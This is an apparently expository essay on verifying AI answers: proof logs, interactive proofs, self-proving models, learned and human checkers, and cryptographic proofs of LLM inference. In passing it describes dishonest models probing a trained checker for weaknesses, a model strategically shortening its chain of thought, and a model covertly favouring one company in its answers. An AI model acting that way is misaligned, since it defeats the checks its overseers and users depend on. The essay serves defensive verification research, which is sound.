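A SAT solver looks for true-or-false values for the variables of a logical formula that make the whole formula true. If it finds them, those values are the certificate. If none exist, the solver can supply a log of the facts it derived in reaching that conclusion, and this log can be enormous. *Practical SAT Solving* (Iser and Schreiber, 2025) describes how a checker confirms each line of the log. The checker assumes the opposite of the line and follows the immediate consequences. If they contradict each other, it accepts the line and can use it to check later ones.

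A triangle, for example, has no two-colouring. The log might contain only the line "point 1 is red". To test that line, the checker assumes that point 1 is green. Points 2 and 3 must then both be red, which is impossible because they are joined. Point 1 is therefore red, so points 2 and 3 must both be green. That is impossible for the same reason, so no two-colouring exists.

*Schur Number Five* settled a century-old question with such a log. The question is how far you can go in giving each of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on one of five colours, so that no *a*, *b* and *c* of the same colour satisfy *a* + *b* = *c*. The limit is 160. A list of 160 colours certifies that 160 is possible, but the certificate that 161 is impossible takes up two million gigabytes. A checker that had itself been formally proved correct needed about 36 years of processor time to go through it. With such a log, the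 user doesn't have to trust the solver, but checking it can take nearly as much computation as solving the problem.

### Why random questions help a weak checker

A checker that makes random choices can often do much less work. An old partial check of multiplication compares remainders after division by 9. For 47 × 36, the factors leave remainders of 2 and 0, so the product must leave 0. The wrong answer 1,682 leaves 8, so the check rejects it. But the wrong answer 1,629 leaves 0 and passes, and someone who knows the check can always choose an error that passes. Suppose instead that the checker waits for the answer and then divides by a random prime below 100. The answer 1,629 is off by 63, so it passes only if the prime is 3 or 7, 2 of the 25 possibilities. For numbers with thousands of digits, this takes far less work than multiplying them again.

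In an interactive proof, the checker also puts questions to the prover, the party that wants its claim accepted. According to *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025), Goldwasser and colleagues introduced the idea in 1985. It requires two properties:

completeness: if the claim is true, an honest prover gets it accepted with high probability

soundness: if the claim is false, no prover gets it accepted with probability above *s*

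(This completeness has nothing to do with the property of the same name in Jia and colleagues' work, which concerns screening off.)

For example, a model might answer that two large graphs are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. Nobody knows a type of short certificate that works for every such pair. But the checker can test the answer without comparing the graphs itself. It tosses a coin to pick one of them, shuffles its labels and asks the model which graph it came from. If the graphs differ, a strong enough model can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled copy gives no clue to which one was picked, so even a model with unlimited computing power is right only half the time. Its chance of getting twenty such questions right is less than one in a million.

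*State of the Art Report* (2023), a review of verified computation, cites Shamir's 1992 theorem that interactive proofs exist for every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. That includes many problems with no known short certificate, but the honest prover may need an astronomical amount of time. Doubly-efficient interactive proofs keep the prover's work, as well as the verifier's, within practical bounds, and *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) proposes them for AI safety. Another variant, called an argument, is sound only against provers with limited computing power. Some working software already uses interaction. *iSMC* (2026), for example, adds it to a tool that checks whether a system's design meets its specification.

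### Training a model to prove its answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, put a trained model in the role of the prover. The model receives a question *x*, gives an answer *y* and then answers the questions of a checker V that a person wrote and proved sound. They define the model's verifiability as

P(V accepts *y*), for *x* drawn from a given distribution and *y* from the model

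A model is β-Self-Proving if its verifiability is at least β. Such a model answers correctly with probability at least β − *s*, because V accepts wrong answers with probability at most *s*.

Soundness is the stronger guarantee. It is a property of the checker and holds for every question and every prover, even one with unlimited computing power that has read the checker's code. Verifiability is a property of the model and is only an average over the distribution of questions, so a model that proves 96% of its answers on average might prove none on some unusual kind of question. The user would then have no certified answer, but the checker would still reject a wrong one, except with probability *s*.

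Amit and colleagues propose two ways to train such a model. Transcript Learning trains the model to reproduce the prover's side of recorded conversations in which an honest prover convinced the checker. Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback needs no recordings. The model exchanges messages with the checker, and training makes those messages more likely whenever the checker accepts. A model that never convinces the checker learns nothing this way, so the researchers start with Transcript Learning.

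They prove that, under certain assumptions, Transcript Learning produces a model with an expected verifiability of at least 1 − ε from

*N* ≥ 4 *C*² *B*₁² *B*₂² / ε²

recorded conversations. *C* is the largest number of tokens the prover sends in one conversation, *B*₁ limits how sharply the model's log-probabilities change with its parameters, and *B*₂ limits the size of a parameter setting that reproduces the recordings well enough. With the other quantities fixed, halving ε takes four times as many conversations, and so does doubling the length of the prover's messages. The theorem also assumes that the probability of reproducing a recording is a concave function of the parameters, so that training can't get stuck on a lower peak. Amit and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't hold for neural networks in general. They have no such theorem for the reinforcement learning method.

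In the experiment, a network with 6.3 million parameters, tiny by current standards, received two numbers up to 10,000 and had to give their greatest common divisor along with two other numbers that certify it. The checker sends the network no queries and never accepts a wrong answer, so *s* = 0.

| Training | Right answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
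| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| … then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript Learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

For the run in the last row, the recordings also contained steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to compute the certificate. That run took about 75 minutes on one processor, while the reinforcement learning took more than a month. The model also proved answers for pairs that needed more steps than the recordings contained, so it did more than copy the steps it had seen.

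Out of 1,000 pairs, the model in the second row would answer about 988 correctly and prove 603. Every proved answer is right, but 385 of the 397 answers that the checker rejects are also right, so a rejection is weak evidence of a mistake. With intermediate steps, the checker rejects only 40 answers, of which 26 are right. Teaching the model to prove its answers lowered its accuracy by about one point.

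The method needs a sound checker and, so far, a separately trained model for each kind of question. Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a common way to train language models, as a way to implement their second method. But when the reward comes from comparing the model's answer with a stored one, as in DeepSeek-R1's training, this check can't be run on new questions. A user gets a certificate only if the checker also works without being given the correct answer.

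### When the checker is learned too

Nobody can write a short, sound checker for whether a program meets a loosely worded request. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) therefore makes the checker a neural network too. It learns from labelled examples while exchanging messages with one or more stronger models, called provers, that may try to mislead it. Kirchner and colleagues' training for readable solutions is a version of this in which the prover sends a single message.

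A trained checker is not guaranteed to be sound. Training usually minimises the checker's average error, and a checker with an average error of 1% might be wrong every time on one claim in a hundred. A dishonest model can search for those claims. Hammond and Adam-Day would prefer to minimise the largest error on any input, but a checker can only be trained on the examples it has, and even if it judges all of them correctly, it may still fail on other claims or with other provers.

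The hope is that training will end in an equilibrium, where neither network gains by changing its strategy, and that this equilibrium will be a valid proof system. Whether it is depends partly on which network commits to a strategy first. If the prover does, the checker only has to handle that prover's messages and may accept false proofs from others. If the checker does, the prover looks for its weaknesses, so the checker does best to have none. For yes-or-no claims with one-message proofs, Paradise's MIT lecture *Self-Proving Models* (2026) listed the checker-first order as the only one in which an equilibrium guarantees completeness and soundness. But this depends on which strategies the networks can use. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that, with fewer restrictions on those strategies, a checker-first equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid proof system.

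*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) shows what it would take for a learned checker to stay sound. Suppose a developer has *H* candidate checkers, one of which is perfect. They could collect *m* examples of valid reasoning, cross out every candidate that rejects one of them, and accept new reasoning only if all the remaining candidates do. The perfect candidate always survives, so no invalid reasoning passes. The paper proves that a sound checker can be learned in this setting which rejects valid reasoning at a rate of at most about

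(*H* + log(1/δ)) / *m*

with probability 1 − δ. A thousand candidates would call for many thousands of examples, and a neural network has vastly more possible settings than that. *Verify to Amplify* (2026), which studies the trade-off between accepting bad reasoning and rejecting good reasoning, leaves open what happens when people mislabel examples or no candidate is perfect.

### When the checker is a person

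People make mistakes even when they carry out a sound check. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out what happens when a person questions a model about one claim, rejects it at the first failed check and accepts it after enough passes. Suppose that in every round, whatever came before, a false claim passes with probability at most *q* and a true one with probability at least *p*. Both figures allow for the person's errors, and *p* also allows for poor answers from an honest model. After *k* rounds,

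P(accepting a false claim) ≤ *q*ᵏ

P(accepting a true claim) ≥ *p*ᵏ

With *q* = 0.52 and *p* = 0.97, for instance, a single check may accept a false claim up to 52% of the time. Five checks lower that limit to 3.8% and still accept a true claim at least 86% of the time. Ten checks lower the limit to 0.14%, but they guarantee accepting a true claim only 74% of the time. Someone who wants to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 80% of true ones can use five, six or seven checks. People also get tired, which lowers *p* as the review goes on.

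A *q* near one half is realistic for some tasks. To check that the product of two large matrices A and B is C, a person can pick a random column *r* of 0s and 1s and compare A(B*r*) with C*r*. If C is wrong, at least half of the possible columns reveal the error, and the check takes much less arithmetic than multiplying A by B. In Zhang and colleagues' version of this example, five such checks met the error targets, while multiplying the matrices directly with the same total effort did not. Zhang and colleagues assumed how demanding each task would be instead of measuring it.

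Random checks work much less well when an error sits in one place. If a conference schedule has 200 requirements and breaks one of them, an organiser who checks one at random has a 1-in-200 chance of finding the conflict. Two hundred random picks would still miss it 37% of the time, whereas checking each requirement once would find it.

Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which a second language model played the person. Answers that it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. No people took part, so *p* and *q* remain unknown for human reviewers. In earlier experiments that Zhang and colleagues cite, each judge saw only one step of an argument, and their judgments varied so widely that the combined verdict was unreliable.

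### Which questions have certificates?

Short certificates exist for many questions that ask for an object with stated properties, such as a schedule without conflicts or the factors of a number. Some claims that no better answer exists also have short certificates. A program that pairs up as many people as possible, given who can work with whom, can attach labels that prove no larger set of pairs exists. For other claims of this kind, the only known certificates may be as long as the log for 161.

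The theorem on interactive proofs covers only problems with an exact definition of a right answer, so Paradise's lecture is generous in describing them as covering "any problem you could dream of solving". McConnell and colleagues require the same kind of definition for certificates. When Mehlhorn and Näher wrote checkers for LEDA, they found hidden assumptions even in their own specifications.

Most of what people ask a model has no such definition. If a model gives a party a 70% chance of winning an election, no program can confirm the figure before the vote. The result won't settle it either, since a party with a 30% chance sometimes wins. A long record of forecasts can show whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, but that average doesn't guarantee the next forecast. Advice on whether to accept a job depends on what the person values. Zhang and colleagues exclude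 statements without a definite truth value from their analysis.

A checker can still certify some things about such an answer, for example that a quoted poll appears in its source or that the arithmetic is right. Zhang and colleagues describe other work that goes further. It represents a task as a computation that sometimes requires a person's judgment, and its protocols let a checker catch a false claim about the outcome using only a few of those judgments. But the protocols treat the person's judgments as correct by definition, so a certified answer can still be wrong if those judgments are wrong.

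Factual questions that need an expensive experiment fall in between. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026), in *Refereed Learning*, consider a researcher who wants to know which of two models better predicts how proteins interact. Two competing provers report the experimental results for test cases the researcher chose. If they disagree about a result, the researcher runs that one experiment and believes whichever prover was right. This saves nearly all the laboratory work, but the answer is guaranteed only if at least one prover is honest.

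### How the model found the answer

A certificate, like a Lean proof, shows that an answer is correct however the model reached it, even if the model copied the answer from a note. Amit and colleagues' network always writes its answer, the divisor, before any intermediate steps. Those steps helped the network find the certificate, but the answer could not have depended on them because the network had already written it.

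McConnell and colleagues count it as an advantage that the check doesn't depend on how the program works. A company can keep its program secret and users can still trust the results. Even if someone has tampered with the program, an answer that passes the check is correct. They also explain that a full record of the computation would make a poor certificate, because the user would have to know that the program is correct before concluding anything from the record, and certificates are meant to make that unnecessary. Zero-knowledge proofs go furthest in separating the answer from the computation, since they convince the checker that a claim is true while revealing nothing else. An execution proof, by contrast, concerns only the computation.

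The lack of a record of how the model chose its answer matters when many different answers would pass, as with the control system that a model designs and proves safe. A conference may have thousands of schedules without conflicts, and a model could consistently pick one that gives the best slots to speakers from one company.

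## Can one prove which computation produced an answer?

A certificate can confirm that a conference schedule has no conflicts, but not which model wrote it. Someone who uses a model over the internet receives only text. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that the user couldn't tell if the provider ran a different model, rounded the model's weights more coarsely than advertised, or cut the answer short. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), an attacker might also have tampered with the text.

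An execution proof rules these possibilities out. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights *W*. With each answer *y*, it then proves that

*y* = F(*W*, *x*, *r*)

where *x* is the prompt, *r* stands for the random numbers that decide which tokens the program draws, and F is the model's exact arithmetic. Researchers call this field zero-knowledge machine learning, because many of the proofs also keep the weights secret.

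### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

Most of a network's arithmetic consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a provider multiplies A by B and reports C:

```
A = | 1  2 |    B = | 5  6 |    C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |        | 7  8 |        | 43  51 |
```

The last entry should be 50. The random-column check from the previous section, which the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised, catches the error. If the random column is (3, 5), multiplying it by B gives (45, 61), and multiplying that by A gives (167, 379). Multiplying (3, 5) by C gives (167, 384) instead.

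The check misses this error only if the second random number is 0. If the checker works with remainders after division by a prime of about 2.1 billion, and picks its random numbers from all the possible remainders, any wrong C has at most a 1 in 2.1 billion chance of passing. For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, the usual method of multiplying A by B takes 125 billion multiplications, while the check takes 75 million.

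Freivalds' check still requires the checker to have all three matrices, which for a language model means the weights and every intermediate result. A cryptographic proof removes this requirement with three tools. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes them as the building blocks of most such systems.

The first is the commitment. After publishing it, the provider can't change the weights, but can later reveal particular values and prove that they match it.

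The second is the sumcheck protocol, which confirms a long sum without adding it up. The top-left entry of C is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. The formula *a*(*t*) = 1 + *t* gives the first row of A at *t* = 0 and *t* = 1, and *b*(*t*) = 5 + 2*t* gives the first column of B. The provider multiplies the formulas and sends

*g*(*t*) = 5 + 7*t* + 2*t*²

The checker confirms that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 5 + 14 = 19. It then picks a random *t*, say 3, and asks the provider to reveal *a*(3) = 4 and *b*(3) = 11 from the commitments. Their product is 44, which matches *g*(3). A provider who claimed 20 would have to send a different quadratic, and two different quadratics agree for at most two values of *t*. Doubling the number of products in the sum adds one round, so a sum of 4,096 products takes 12 rounds. Random weights can combine all the entries of C into one number, much as in Freivalds' check, so that one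 sum covers the whole matrix product.

The third tool handles functions that are awkward to write as sums and products. The provider instead proves that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table.

These pieces have to fit together across layers. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately, so several machines can work in parallel, and publishes a fingerprint of the numbers passing between layers. Different numbers can also leave the same remainder. With the prime 5, for instance, 1,692 and 1,682 both leave 2, so a provider could swap one for the other. Solberg's system prevents this by limiting the size of every quantity.

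The provider derives the random numbers by hashing its own earlier messages, so nobody has to send them, and anyone can repeat the hashing later. Under standard assumptions about the hash function, the chance of fooling Solberg's checker is about 1 in 2¹⁰³.

### From 13 billion parameters to 400 billion

Producing a proof takes far more computation than checking it because the proof has to account for every intermediate value. When a 32-billion-parameter model processes 16,384 tokens, Solberg's prover commits to about 600 billion numbers.

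Xia and colleagues collect results for the 2024 system zkLLM and a 2026 system from the start-up Attestable. *DiFR* (2025) and *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cite two more general tools from 2025. Anthropic and its collaborators released FlashProve in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports its results.

| System | Model | Proving time per token | Proof size | Checking time |
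|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 0.39 s | under 0.2 MB | – |
| General compiler, 2025 | Llama 2, 7 billion | 2,646 s | – | – |
| zkPyTorch | Llama 3, 8 billion | 150 s | – | – |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 0.019 s | 4.6–8.3 MB | – |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 0.023 s | 141 MB | 19 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 0.009 s | 19 MB | 17 s |

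Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for any one token, so FlashProve's work per token is closer to zkLLM's than the models' total parameter counts suggest. The hardware also differs. zkLLM ran on an older graphics processor than the last three systems, and noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* gives the zkPyTorch figure as the time on a single processor core.

"Per token" includes prompt tokens, which makes some systems look more useful than they are. By default, a FlashProve proof covers a single new token after 1,024 tokens of text. An option covers every token of a reply, but checks them against a looser rule than "the most probable token". Solberg's proof covers the whole reply, including how the program drew each token and why it stopped. A provider commits to the weights only once, and newer systems prove a whole sequence together. But *DiFR* repeats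 an estimate that assumes a new proof and a new commitment for each token, by which zkLLM would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply, plus 23 days for commitments.

Proving a computation still takes much more time than running it. FlashProve takes about 72 times as much processor time as ordinary inference, and about 94 times under the heaviest load tested. Solberg's system takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same integer model, at a reported cost of 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. Its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and an outsider could reconstruct the weights from about 19,000 proofs, so the system suits only models whose weights are already public.

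### The integer model is a different model

Ordinary inference uses floating-point numbers, and the rounding depends on the order in which a chip adds them. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different results on two machines, and one changed token can change all the text after it. A proof needs a function with exactly one right output, so Sable and FlashProve replace the model with a version that uses only integers. Solberg measured the loss:

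| Model | Exam questions (MMLU) | Grade-school problems (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83.2% → 81.8% | 88.6% → 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.8% → 80.4% | 93.9% → 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 79.6% → 78.0% | 92.7% → 91.4% |

Common 8-bit versions of the same models lost about half a point at most. For Qwen2.5-32B, more precise numbers in the attention calculation would close about a third of the gap in perplexity, but proofs would take an estimated 30–68% longer.

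The integer version can also reason differently. On the grade-school problems, the original Qwen3-32B opened 92 of its 1,319 answers in a rambling step-by-step style ("Okay, let's see"), while the integer version opened 527 that way and one of the common 8-bit versions opened 324. So if researchers find that the original model's answers depend on its reasoning, they need to repeat the test on the version whose computation the provider proves.

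### Cheaper substitutes and what they assume

Trusted hardware requires far less computation. A chip signs a statement about the program it ran, using a key that its manufacturer installed. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that users then have to trust the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and trust that the chip resists attacks that extract secrets from its physical behaviour.

An auditor could instead rerun a random sample of a provider's replies. If the provider used a cheaper model for 1% of them, a sample of 100 would include at least one such reply 63% of the time, and a sample of 500 more than 99% of the time. Sampling gives no guarantee about any particular reply outside the sample. The auditor also needs the weights, the full prompt and the random numbers used to generate each reply, and has to allow for rounding differences between machines. *TOPLOC* reduces the resources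 needed for the comparison by having the provider store 258 bytes of fingerprints for every 32 tokens.

Storing the weights is itself a burden, since a 70-billion-parameter Llama model takes up 140 GB. With the protocol in Gupta, Katz and Miers (2026), *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference*, a client that has someone else run the model needs to store only 179 MB.

If two providers run the same model and report different results, a referee can find the first step where they differ and redo only that step. This works only if one of the providers is honest and the same computation produces identical numbers on both of their machines.

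Other methods keep the commitments but check only part of the computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate values and then reveals those along a random path through the network. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, committing took 6 milliseconds and checking took 12 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce its proof and 2.36 seconds to check it. But this method can detect only errors that lie on the chosen path. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves the computation in a random selection of layers, and reached 70 billion parameters in a single run. That model has 80 layers, so if a provider cheated in one of them, a sample of eight would include it 10% of the time.

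Song's design checks random blocks of the ordinary floating-point computation, with an allowance for rounding, so the provider doesn't need an integer version. If at least half of the work in a category is bad, the chance that 105 random samples all miss it is at most 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. Even a provider who tried 2⁶⁴ times would almost certainly fail. But one who skipped slightly less than half the work could pass every time, because Song's default settings tolerate that much. Lowering the threshold to a tenth requires 691 samples per category.

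### A correct run of a model that ignores its reasoning

Of the methods for binding answers to reasoning, only a full execution proof verifies the entire computation, including everything inside each forward pass. But it doesn't show whether the stated reasoning is valid or whether the model used it.

In the earlier runs on 47 × 36, one model took its answer from the written sum, one copied 1,682 from the note, and one computed the product silently before writing the working. A provider could prove that all three runs were executed correctly. For the copied answer, the proof would show that this network outputs 1,682 after correct working that ends in 1,692. Copying from the note is part of the function F, so a correct execution includes it.

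The provider's machine holds a complete record of the computation while it builds the proof. But that record is billions of unlabeled numbers, and a zero-knowledge proof is designed to hide them.

In Song's system, the statement to be proved covers hidden prompts and hidden chains of thought, so a provider who secretly lowered the model's reasoning effort could not prove the reply. But Song says the system doesn't protect against a model that strategically shortens its own chain of thought.

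An execution proof can still prevent a provider from showing users a tidier version of the reasoning than the model wrote, if the proof covers every token and the reasoning is public. Pogorelec notes that an outside evaluator currently can't confirm that the model it tested is the one the provider serves. With a commitment to the model's weights, users would know that the reply came from the same weights that were tested.

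A provider should even be able to prove the result of a test of necessity while keeping its model secret. It would prove one run with the original total of 1,692 and another in which the evaluator had changed the total to 1,702, and anyone could see whether the answer changed. This is an inference from what the proofs cover, and none of these systems is reported to have done it.

### Proving that the answering step never saw the question

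A bottleneck guarantees that the answer comes from the text alone, but users have to trust the provider to remove the question. An execution proof could replace that trust. The provider would publish the reasoning *c* and prove that

answer = F(*W*, *c*, *r*)

Because the question isn't among the inputs, an outsider could confirm that it affects the answer only through the reasoning. No one appears to have combined the two methods this way, and this claim is also an inference from how they work.

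The proof would have to rule out several ways the answer could bypass the written reasoning. It must start from the written tokens and recompute all the internal states, because states left over from reading the question could carry the note's 1,682, as they can when a mask only hides the question. The answering step can't have a hidden prompt, since that could contain the question. The provider must also commit to the weights before the question arrives. Finally, the provider can't be free to choose *r*, because if the answering model gives 1,682 some small probability, the provider could try different random numbers until that answer came up. Solberg's system already derives the random numbers from a number that the client supplies.

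Even then, the bottleneck's own loophole would remain, because the model that writes the reasoning could still settle on an answer first.

Some bottlenecks would not need a proof. If the reasoning is a short program, or the answering model is small and public, users can run that step themselves and compare the result. A cryptographic proof is useful when the answering model is secret or too large for them to run.
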